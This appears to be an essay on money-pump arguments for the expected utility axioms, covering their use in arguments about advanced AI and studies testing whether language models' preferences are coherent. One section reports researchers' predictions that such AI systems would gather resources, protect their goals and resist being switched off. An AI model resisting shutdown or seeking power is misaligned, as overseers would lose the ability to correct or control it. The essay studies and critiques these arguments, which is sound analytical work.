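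Gustafsson has another scheme for the Allais choices, which works whatever the person prefers between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If a fair coin lands heads, the person gets an 11% chance of $1 million and can pay $2 to swap it for a 10% chance of $5 million. If it lands tails, they get a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and can pay $2 to swap it for a sure million. Someone with the usual Allais preferences would swap in either case. But before the toss, the person has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether they plan to make both swaps or neither. They are therefore certain to pay $2 without improving their odds.

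If they can pay $1 before the toss to call off the swaps, they should, since paying leaves the probabilities the same and makes every result $1 better. They then pay for something they could have kept for free by refusing every offer. The only premise this argument adds to those of the basic pump is that it is better to have the same probabilities with every result improved. Buchak's risk-weighted agent, who cares about a guaranteed minimum, accepts that premise, so such an agent can't escape the argument by appealing to caution and has to reject separability or one of the other premises.

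### The weaker argument for continuity

An agent that puts survival first and money second satisfies independence, so it still prefers its plans as chance events unfold, and the money pump against agents that violate independence doesn't work on it. Its flaw might be that it would pay any amount of money for even a slightly better chance of survival.

Suppose an agent has $100 and faces a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. It prefers living with $50 to living with nothing, and living with nothing to any lottery with a risk of death. It would therefore pay $50 to remove the risk, and would pay the same amount no matter how much smaller the risk was. The opposite violation is to prefer any chance of eternal life to any sum of money. An agent with this preference would pay a fixed sum for the chance, however close to zero it was.

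*Money-Pump Arguments* calls this "almost a money-pump argument", because the agent does get something for its money. The argument therefore replaces the rule against paying for what one could keep for free with a new principle, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount when the result is arbitrarily likely to be the same as if one had declined. Gustafsson grants that this principle may be less plausible than the original. He defends it by noting that an agent that values survival infinitely more than money should pay any finite amount for the smallest gain in safety, which seems fanatical.

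This objection requires only a single purchase, without foresight or stages. But the agent is consistent throughout. It buys a small amount of what it values most, and it would explain the purchase the same way before and after. Someone who accepts absolute priorities has already accepted the price that the argument presents as absurd, so the argument mainly persuades people who already doubted those priorities.

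### Paying to stay ignorant

An agent that plans one choice but later makes another may also have reason to avoid information. Suppose the median chooser must pick between its 65% and 60% options in advance, unless it asks to hear first whether it has escaped the bad branch. If it picks without hearing, it takes the 65% option, and its prospects have a median of $100. It would pay $99 not to hear, because after hearing it would take the 60% option whenever the choice matters, which lowers the median of its prospects to $0.

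*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows that for every violation of independence, there is a situation in which the agent would decline free information. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a mixture containing Y to the same mixture with X in its place. If it learned the outcome of the chance event before choosing, it would take X whenever the event allowed a choice, and so would get the mixture with X. Without that information, it can choose the mixture with Y, which it prefers. An expected utility maximiser never has this reason to decline free information.

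The argument requires only that the agent can predict its later choice, not that it agrees with that choice beforehand. Wakker does assume that the information changes nothing except the probabilities, so he sets aside people who refuse to hear bad news because it would frighten them or make them responsible for acting on it. He concedes that this can look circular, since one could explain away any violation of independence by saying that the information must have changed something else. He suggests reading the argument as a proposal about how to describe decision problems.

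Replying the following year in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, Sobel (1989) points out that the result depends on the assumption that one chance event decides both mixtures. If separate throws of a die decided them, someone who heard both results could often pick the mixture that had turned out better, and so might welcome the news. But he accepts the only claim the argument needs, that a person who violates independence can face a choice in which they would refuse information for reasons they consider rational.

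In the same set of commentaries, the economist David Kelsey describes someone who may have a gene that will kill them at around 40. They decline the test because they don't want to live with the knowledge until then, even though the result wouldn't change anything they could do. Kelsey finds it hard to call this irrational. Wakker answers that if the knowledge affected neither actions nor utilities, the person should be indifferent, and he suspects that living with the knowledge is a worse outcome. That seems right about the gene, but the median chooser has no feelings about the news and avoids it only because of what it would do after learning it.

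Partial information can harm such agents, but Schlee shows in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* that full information never hurts an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom. The agent can then pick the better result in every case, so no plan made without that information does better. Suppose one numbered ticket decides both of the median chooser's options, with the 65% option winning on tickets 1 to 65 out of 100 and the 60% option on tickets 1 to 60. If the agent saw the ticket first, it would take $101 on tickets 1 to 60 and $100 on tickets 61 to 65. Its overall chance of a prize would be 51.25% and its median $100, as good as under its original plan.

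### Foresight and keeping to the plan

Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three kinds of agent in these problems. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed when it chooses now. A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and follows it.

Sophistication protects the median chooser from one kind of loss. Suppose it begins with the plan that includes the 60% option. A myopic agent would pay to switch to the plan with the 65% option and then, if it escaped the bad branch, pay a few cents to switch back. A sophisticated agent foresees the second payment and keeps its money. But the same foresight leads it to pay $99 to commit to the 65% option.

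The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argues that the sophisticated agent has done nothing wrong, because it can't make its later self take the 65% option, so the better course was never available to it. This defends the payment, but Gustafsson is criticizing the agent's preferences, and nobody but the agent prevents it from following the plan.

Edward McClennen, another philosopher, defended resolute choice in 1990. A resolute median chooser plans to take the 65% option and does so when the time comes, even though it would prefer the 60% option if it had made no plan. It pays nothing and gets the lottery it wanted at the start.

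*Money-Pump Arguments* finds six explanations in the literature of how the agent can follow its plan, and rejects all of them. In the simplest, the agent acts against its preference at the moment of choice. Gustafsson calls this irrational, since the preference is supposed to cover everything the agent cares about. A defender could reply that following the plan still beats what the agent would have had without one, but when the agent chooses, its alternative is a 60% chance of $101, which it prefers.

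Perhaps adopting the plan changes what the agent prefers, or removes its ability to do anything else. If the agent has to give up its preferences to avoid a loss, that counts against those preferences. The ability to bind itself at the start is an extra option that the scheme didn't include. If we add that option and charge a fee for it, the agent pays again.

The agent may instead care about keeping to its plans. Gustafsson replies that if this is a separate, second-order preference, it should already be part of the agent's overall preferences. If keeping to the plan is part of the outcome, the agent compares "a 65% chance of $100, having kept to the plan" with "a 60% chance of $101, having broken it". He then asks why anyone should care about the plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it have gone, and compares this to worrying about sunk costs. The last version tells the agent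 to follow its plan unless it prefers not to. That can help an agent with incomplete preferences, but not the median chooser, which prefers to break its plan.

The sunk-cost comparison is convincing for someone who refuses a good offer because they once turned down a better one. It is less clear for the median chooser, which planned for its chance of a prize across both branches. Gustafsson is right that the chooser can no longer do anything about the bad branch, but the two sides disagree about whether it should stop caring about that branch.

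*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that the money pump doesn't force an agent to accept independence, whether the agent values lotteries in their own right or only as ways of getting outcomes. If it values in their own right the lotteries open to it when it acts, then taking the 60% option gets it what it wants at that moment, and a sure loss of money along the way doesn't prove that it failed by its own standards. If it values only outcomes in their own right, paying for nothing is plainly a failure. But its later preference for the 60% option is then only a view about means, with no special authority, so the agent is free to ignore it and keep to the plan.

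The first half of the dilemma has a serious drawback, as the paper acknowledges. If attitudes to lotteries are beyond criticism, we can't criticise even someone who prefers a dominated lottery. On the second half, a defender of independence can still ask why an agent that cares only about outcomes should adopt the median plan in the first place.

### Counting the risks already run

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects separability. He argues that an agent that violates independence has consumed the risks it has already run, and that these risks can still matter to its later choices, just as someone choosing a dessert may reasonably care what the main course was.

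On this view, the median chooser evaluates its remaining options together with the branch that didn't happen. After escaping the bad branch, it still compares an overall 51.25% chance of a prize with a 47.5% chance, and takes the 65% option. This requires no willpower, because the chooser prefers the 65% option at every stage, so the scheme can't make it pay.

Some people's preferences do seem to work this way. Suppose the parent who prefers to toss a coin for the car does so, and her son wins. If only the remaining possibilities mattered to her, she would prefer to toss again after every toss. The obvious reason to stop is that her daughter has already had a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson, who discuss a similar case by Peter Diamond, explain the preference by supposing that chances have value in themselves, and that a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good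 itself. They conclude that someone who cares about chances in this way can reasonably reject both separability and reduction.

Fairness gives the parent a reason to remember the toss, but it is harder to find a reason for the median chooser to remember the bad branch. If that branch had offered a 30% chance of $101 instead of a 10% chance of $100, the plan with the 60% option would have had a median of $101 and the other plan a median of $100, so the agent would now take the 60% option. The agent has the same money and the same two options in either case, yet the right choice depends on how well it would have done in the bad branch, which didn't happen.

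Irving LaValle argues that without independence, an agent can't cut off a decision tree at a convenient point and summarise the rest. To trust its first choice, it would need a tree covering everything relevant to its preferences in "the future of the universe". If earlier risks also count, the tree has to cover the past too. A median chooser that has forgotten the odds of a gamble it survived years ago may not know what to choose today.

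### Refusing to combine the stages

The agent can instead keep separability and give up reduction, applying the median rule to one stage at a time. It values the 60% option at $101 and the bad branch at $0, so it treats the plan as a 75% chance of $101, which has a median of $101. It values the plan with the 65% option at $100 by the same method. The agent prefers the 60% option both before and at the time of the choice, so it has no reason to bind itself.

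But the agent now cares whether the chances come in one stage or two. Overall, the plan with the 60% option gives a 45% chance of $101, a 2.5% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. A single draw with the same chances has a median of $0, so the agent would pay $100 to have them come in two stages instead. It would even choose the two-stage version over a single draw with a 49% chance of $101, although that draw dominates the two-stage version.

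An agent that cares only about the final results has no reason to treat the two versions differently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory counts them as one lottery, so an agent that escapes the problem by treating them differently has replaced its ranking of lotteries with a ranking of something else.

### Choosing a policy for a couple

The most ambitious reply is to judge whole policies, and to carry out the best one even in situations nobody planned for. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant illustrates this with a married couple. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob feels more strongly, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it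 doesn't, because the more likely outcome already favors Bob so much.

A rule that multiplies Alice's expected utility by Bob's produces these choices. Let Alice's utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California be 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and Bob's 1, 3 and 10. With only two cities, Boston scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and Atlanta 1 × 1 = 1. With the job in prospect, the two policies compare as follows:

| If the offer fails | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
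|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Atlanta | 0.6 | 8.2 | 4.92 |
| Move to Boston | 0.5 | 8.6 | 4.30 |

Every lottery gets one score, so the couple's ranking is complete and transitive. It violates independence because adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reverses their preference between the other two cities.

An exploiter might wait until the California offer falls through and then propose to send them to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they still take into account that they might have gone to California and are content to carry out their policy. He adds that even if they had counted on California and never discussed what to do without it, they could still ask which policy they would have chosen, and move to Atlanta.

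The couple avoid the pump by rejecting separability, so they face the same difficulty as Machina's agent. If Bob's chance of an offer had been 10%, the rule would have favoured Boston, by 1.85 to about 1.81. So two couples with identical tastes, neither of which got the offer, would move to different cities because one had been more likely to get it. Perhaps that is fair, since Bob had a very good chance and Alice gave up something to let him have it.

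They might also describe the outcomes more fully and treat "Atlanta after a good chance of California" as different from plain "Atlanta", which removes the conflict with independence. But in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, any outcome can occur with any probability, including certainty, and nobody can be certain of ending up in Atlanta *after* an 80% chance of California.

Garrabrant believes that one person can weigh their own different kinds of preference as the couple weigh Alice's and Bob's. That needs a further argument, because Alice can complain if every plan favours Bob, but it is less obvious that anything is unfair when someone who loves the sea chooses where to live based only on their career.

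## What follows for the claim that rational agents maximise expected utility

If every departure from maximising expected utility can lead an agent into a needless loss, and capable agents avoid needless losses, then capable agents should maximise expected utility. Some researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use this argument to predict how future systems will behave. They think expected utility maximisers will pursue goals single-mindedly, gather resources and resist being switched off.

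The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable agent avoids dominated courses of action. A course of action is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. An agent that violates any of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms will take a dominated course of action in some situation.
3. So a capable agent satisfies the axioms and acts as if maximising expected utility.

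### From pizza to probabilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a well-known version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It opens with a money pump in which someone whose preferences among pizza toppings form a cycle pays a penny for the first of three swaps and ends up with their original slice.

The essay's next example is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If he buys the transplant instead of the machine, he spends $900,000 more and saves two fewer lives. To avoid such waste, he must act as if he had a maximum price per life, though purchases that don't fit the remaining budget can complicate this. If he values children and old people differently, his choices must be consistent with some exchange rate between them. Otherwise,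 he could rearrange his spending to save more of one group without saving fewer of the other.

Yudkowsky presents these results as part of a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point towards expected utility. But the pizza example supports only transitivity, which the first axiom already includes, and the rate of exchange needs to hold only within one set of available purchases. Suppose the administrator has $8 million a year and ranks results by the number of children saved multiplied by the number of old people saved. If each life costs $100,000 to save, he saves 40 of each. If the cost for old people rises to $400,000 the next year, he saves 40 children and 10 old people. He gives up one child for each additional old person in the first year and four in the second. No single rate fits both years, but in neither year could he have saved more of one group without saving fewer of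 the other.

The essay introduces probabilities with an offer to exchange an apple for a coin toss that gives an orange on heads and three plums on tails. If an orange is worth two apples and a plum is worth half an apple, accepting is better however the coin lands. But an agent that ranks lotteries by their worst outcome or their median would also accept, so the example gives no reason to rank them by their average.

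Agents that satisfy only the first axiom therefore give reason to doubt the second premise. Some of them, such as the one that prefers a 37% chance of a prize to the prize itself, do take dominated options. But Buchak's risk-weighted agent, with a strictly increasing weighting function, never prefers a dominated lottery in a single choice, although it doesn't maximise expected utility. Violating independence could lead it into a dominated course of action only over a sequence of choices.

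### The missing theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem states the second premise. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies, and it gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. Savage's theorem has the same structure, except that it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

Dutch book theorems show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these theorems restrict beliefs, not preferences.

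The complete class theorem comes closest. It says, roughly, that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances. Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, which an agent that satisfies the first axiom has. But the original version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, also gives each policy an expected loss in each circumstance. The theorem therefore assumes averaging over known chances, which an agent without independence rejects.

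Money-pump arguments can give a reason to think that rational agents satisfy the axioms. Gustafsson offers one for each axiom, although the one for continuity is weaker than the rest. Thornley replies that these arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on premises that could be false, such as the premise that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get.

His main example concerns completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank A against B, or B against A−, a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it had. But its preferences don't force it to do this, because it can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would refuse A−. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A− to B. Thornley argues that the rule works in general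 if the agent foresees the offers and its strict preferences are transitive. Gustafsson's own money pump for completeness is harder to escape, but it too assumes that options the agent has turned down no longer matter.

An agent that ranks only sure outcomes can avoid exploitation in this way because it leaves some lotteries unranked against each other. An agent that ranks every lottery has no such gaps. The median chooser, for example, can keep to its plan only by acting against its preference or by taking past risks into account. Filling the gaps in an agent's preferences can therefore make the agent easier to exploit.

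*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also denies that rationality requires completeness. It reports that many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill the gaps without creating a conflict. It adds that maximising expected utility can take too much computation to be worthwhile.

Calling preferences irrational is also different from predicting that capable agents won't have them. Gustafsson needs only a possible loss to argue that preferences are irrational. But an agent loses money only in situations it actually meets, and avoiding every possible loss may not be worth it.

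Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He suggests that a powerful machine might still look coherent to people because its remaining mistakes would be too subtle for them to notice. That may be true of calculation errors, but people could easily notice the mistake of an agent that refuses fire insurance because it ranks lotteries by their medians.

### Many small gambles

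Stuart Armstrong argues in *Expected utility without the independence axiom* that even an agent that rejects independence may come close to maximising expected utility if it faces enough gambles. He keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, and replaces independence with weaker conditions.

The agent must already have a utility function, and utilities from different gambles must add up. It must also value a lottery at close to the lottery's average utility if the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is small compared with that average. More exactly, for every ε above 0 there must be some δ above 0 such that, for every μ above 0, the agent prefers any lottery with average μ and standard deviation below δμ to getting (1-ε)μ for certain. Finally, the agent must not love risk, meaning it never prefers a lottery with a positive average to getting that average for certain.

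Suppose the agent can accept or refuse n independent gambles, each with average β > 0 and standard deviation below K. If it accepts them all, its average total is nβ. The standard deviation of the total is below K√n, because gains and losses on independent gambles partly cancel out. The ratio of this standard deviation to the average total is less than K/(β√n), which approaches zero as n grows.

Once this ratio is below δ, the agent prefers accepting every gamble to getting (1-ε)nβ for certain. If it refused more than a share ε of the gambles, its average would be below (1-ε)nβ. Because it doesn't love risk, this would be worse than accepting them all, so it must accept at least a share 1-ε. Armstrong extends the result to gambles with different averages, where the accepted gambles must make up nearly all of the total average on offer.

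Buchak's agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars provides a small case. Each gamble wins $200 or loses $100 on the toss of a fair coin. One gamble is worth -100 + 0.5² × 300 = -$25, so the agent refuses it. With three gambles, the total is -$300, $0, $300 or $600, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The package is worth

-300 + 300 × ((7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)²) = $9.38.

| Gambles accepted together | Average total | Value to the agent |
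|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | -$25 |
| 2 | $100 | -$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,155 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | about $491,500 |

For this agent, δ can be about 1.7 times ε, so Armstrong's proof guarantees that it accepts at least 90% of the gambles once there are slightly more than 300. In fact, it accepts all of them whenever there are at least three.

The median chooser doesn't meet Armstrong's condition about risk, but it too can turn down losing gambles when it is offered many of them. Suppose a gamble wins $1 with probability 0.6 and loses $2 otherwise, for an average loss of 20 cents. The median chooser would accept one such gamble, because its median is a gain of $1. If offered 100, it would accept only one, because the median total for all 100 is a loss of $20, and no other number of them has a median as high as $1.

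The argument fails when one gamble is much larger than the rest. If Buchak's agent is offered the 100 gambles and another that wins $200,000 or loses $100,000, it accepts the small ones and refuses the large one, because the small ones barely reduce its spread. The argument also fails when the gambles are strongly correlated. If a single coin toss decides all 100, they amount to one gamble that wins $20,000 or loses $10,000, which the agent values at -$2,500.

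Timing also matters. Suppose the agent learns each result before the next offer and considers only what can still happen. It will refuse the last gamble, because a single gamble is worth -$25. It foresees this refusal, so it evaluates the second-last gamble as a single gamble too and refuses it. By the same reasoning, it refuses all 100. To accept them, it must follow a plan made at the start or count the risks it has already run, which brings back the dispute about resolute choice.

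Armstrong's argument also can't give utilities to an agent that has only a ranking. He notes that a 99.999% chance of £1 is close to a certain £1 only if getting nothing isn't extremely bad. If £1 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of minus 10 billion, the lottery has an enormous spread in utility.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that completeness and transitivity alone are enough if we are content to derive preferences between lotteries from preferences between outcomes, by averaging the outcomes' utilities. This can describe how someone designs a machine, but the designer still has to choose the utilities, because the ranking of outcomes doesn't determine them.

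In the comments on Armstrong's essay, one reader uses the result to defend people who make the Allais choices. Those people faced each choice once, and nobody offered them a series of trades. The reader argues that they would go back to maximising expected utility if they expected to hold many such tickets. Another commenter replies that a money pump can trade the same ticket back and forth without ever playing the gamble, so there is nothing to average out, and cites experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in which people, including gamblers in Las Vegas, did lose money through such trades. But the trades exploited people who chose one bet and put a higher price on another, which is a cycle, so they don't show that someone with a consistent ranking of lotteries would lose money in the same way.

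### When every agent maximises expected utility

Any agent can count as an expected utility maximiser if outcomes are described in enough detail. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) applies this to a version of the Allais choices. Each lottery in the second pair gives a 25% chance of playing the corresponding lottery from the first pair, and nothing otherwise. The common choices violate independence if an outcome is just the sum received, but not if it also includes what the person would have received from the options they rejected.

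*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* goes further and treats the agent's whole history, meaning everything that happens to it and everything it does, as a single outcome. If every history in which the agent behaves exactly as it does has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, then the agent maximises expected utility whatever it does. Even the person who pays a penny to get the same pizza back can have a utility function that gives the highest value to making those three swaps.

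The conclusion of the coherence argument is then true but useless for prediction, because it applies equally to a machine that seeks power and one that always turns left. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly argues that, without restrictions on the utility function, we can infer little from expected utility theory about which goals an advanced AI would pursue.

The usual reply is to restrict which differences between outcomes count. Gustafsson, for example, ignores any difference that rationality requires people to be indifferent to. Regret over rejecting a million can then count, since it is reasonable to mind regret. But getting a pizza slice back after three swaps is the same outcome as keeping it, unless the person has a reason to enjoy swapping.

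This restores the argument's force, but it requires a view about what a rational agent may care about, which the axioms don't contain. Someone who defends the median chooser can say that it reasonably cares about the risks it has run. Gustafsson would deny this, and neither completeness nor transitivity can settle the disagreement.

Another restriction, for predicting AI systems, is to count only the state of the world at some later time. The researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Anna Salamon's essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, suggests talking about agents that care about what will happen in the future instead of von Neumann-Morgenstern agents. An agent that cares only about the distant future has a reason to gather resources and protect its goals. But an agent can also care about following norms or being helpful now, and Byrnes thinks many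 such desires would survive reflection.

He adds that, other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more effect on it than agents with other concerns. This is an argument from competition rather than coherence. Salamon doubts that it always holds, because such an agent might do better by creating others with different motives. For example, an agent that wanted to map one branch of mathematics might create researchers who love mathematics in general, since they would need less supervision.

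### Other stable kinds of mind

In her essay, Salamon asks whether every sufficiently intelligent mind would become an expected utility maximiser, or whether this is one of several self-sustaining patterns. She compares the theorems used to predict that outcome to physics problems with frictionless planes, because both rely on assumptions that are only approximately true. People and AI systems may also act like expected utility maximisers because they have learned to imitate the theory. In that case, other theories could produce other kinds of mind.

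Her tentative example of an alternative is an economy, an idea she credits to Garrabrant. Suppose half the traders want a road and half want a park, and the park's supporters also fear a flood, so they buy contracts that pay out only if a flood comes. If it doesn't come, the road's supporters are richer and have more influence, so the road gets built. Adding a chance of a flood has changed the economy's preference between the road and the park when there is no flood, which violates independence. Yet economies persist and can become more capable over time.

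Salamon doesn't claim to have proved that economies are stable. She knows of no mathematics that explains how an economy protects itself from thieves or invading armies, but also none that explains how an expected utility maximiser would stop new goals from taking over parts of its own mind.

### Are language models' preferences complete and transitive?

Researchers can test some of these ideas by asking a language model to choose between two options thousands of times. A "preference" here is a pattern in the model's answers and needn't involve any feeling.

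Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the questions with the outcomes in reverse order. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility and its own amount of random variation.

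Larger models gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. Cycles among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% that random strict choices would produce. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

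The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers come close to a ranking, but decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness. An agent that finds all outcomes equally good has complete preferences but would show no decisiveness. An agent that can't compare two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B". To tell whether an agent finds two options equally good or can't compare them, the researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the answer changed.

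Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured completeness differently, as the probability that a model answers with one of the permitted labels. This tests whether the model follows the question's format. They gave 12 models choices between portfolios described by their average return and standard deviation. After they corrected for the order of the options, transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1, and every model rejected portfolios with both lower returns and higher risk. But when the two portfolios were identical, several models strongly favoured the option in one position. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also changed the odds between the first two.

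A later replication supports the finding that one ranking fits most answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four subject areas. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and the models passed checks for transitivity. However, the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

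Moral choices gave weaker results. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested each of five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of answers, but the models followed a ranking at least nine times out of ten in only eight sets. No model's answers fitted a ranking in all 12 sets.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that random errors around one ranking can't explain the inconsistencies in models' preferences. In one test, a model had to choose whom a runaway car should sacrifice. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw its answers from several transitive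 rankings, which together produce cycles, as the rankings of Condorcet's voters do.

Their statistical test is stricter than ordinary transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 90% of the time. A rate of 80% would fail, although the ranking is still A, B, C. A failure rules out a single ranking with the same random variation for every option, but not the statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues used, in which some outcomes vary more than others. The models failed in the same way when they compared city populations. Those questions have correct answers, so some of the inconsistency may come from poor knowledge rather than competing values.

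Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, criticise Mazeika and colleagues more directly. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that coherent values should also extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 other statements, repeating every question 20 times. A model passed a comparison if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one.

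| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Writing out their reasoning before answering helped every model, but the largest model wasn't the most consistent. The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. A drop from 50% to 48% doesn't show that the model ranks the better version lower. Even so, the results weaken the claim that coherence simply grows with size.

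Models that estimate someone else's preferences have similar problems. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two items' prices should equal the payment that makes the person indifferent to exchanging them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) adds that a model's preferences change with the context of use.

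### Are their preferences linear in probability?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes and found the difference was smaller in more capable models. The same trend appeared when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as in questions about a future election.

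The fitted scale measures the gap between two outcomes by how consistently a model chooses one over the other, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern measure it by which lotteries an agent finds equally good. An expected utility maximiser could choose just as consistently when the gap is small as when it is large, so the two scales needn't agree, and a mismatch wouldn't prove that a model violates independence.

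Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. To test continuity, they offered models a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched to the gamble and never switched back. To test independence, they checked whether mixing both options with a third lottery reversed the model's preference.

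The prompts for these two tests told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so the tests partly measured whether it followed instructions. The examples also don't distinguish expected utility maximisers from agents that follow rival rules. In the continuity test, a median chooser switches once, when the chance of $30 exceeds 50%, and a worst-case chooser switches once, when that chance reaches 100%. Both pass, although both violate the continuity axiom. In the example for independence, one option gives a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both. The first stochastically dominates the second, so Buchak's agent and the median chooser would also pass.

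Tak and colleagues also estimated how one model, Qwen3-4B, weighs probabilities without being told to maximise money. Its choices between a sure payment and a chance of a larger one closely followed the average payoff, and its estimated weights were almost equal to the stated probabilities. When a prompt told the model to act afraid, it gave much less weight even to high probabilities.

The neutral result fits expected utility, but choices with only one prize can't fully separate an agent's weighting of chances from its utility for money. An agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to the square of the payment would value any chance of a single prize at its average payoff, as would someone who maximises average winnings. The two would differ on a lottery with equal chances of $0, $100 and $200, which the first agent values at about $88 and the second at $100.
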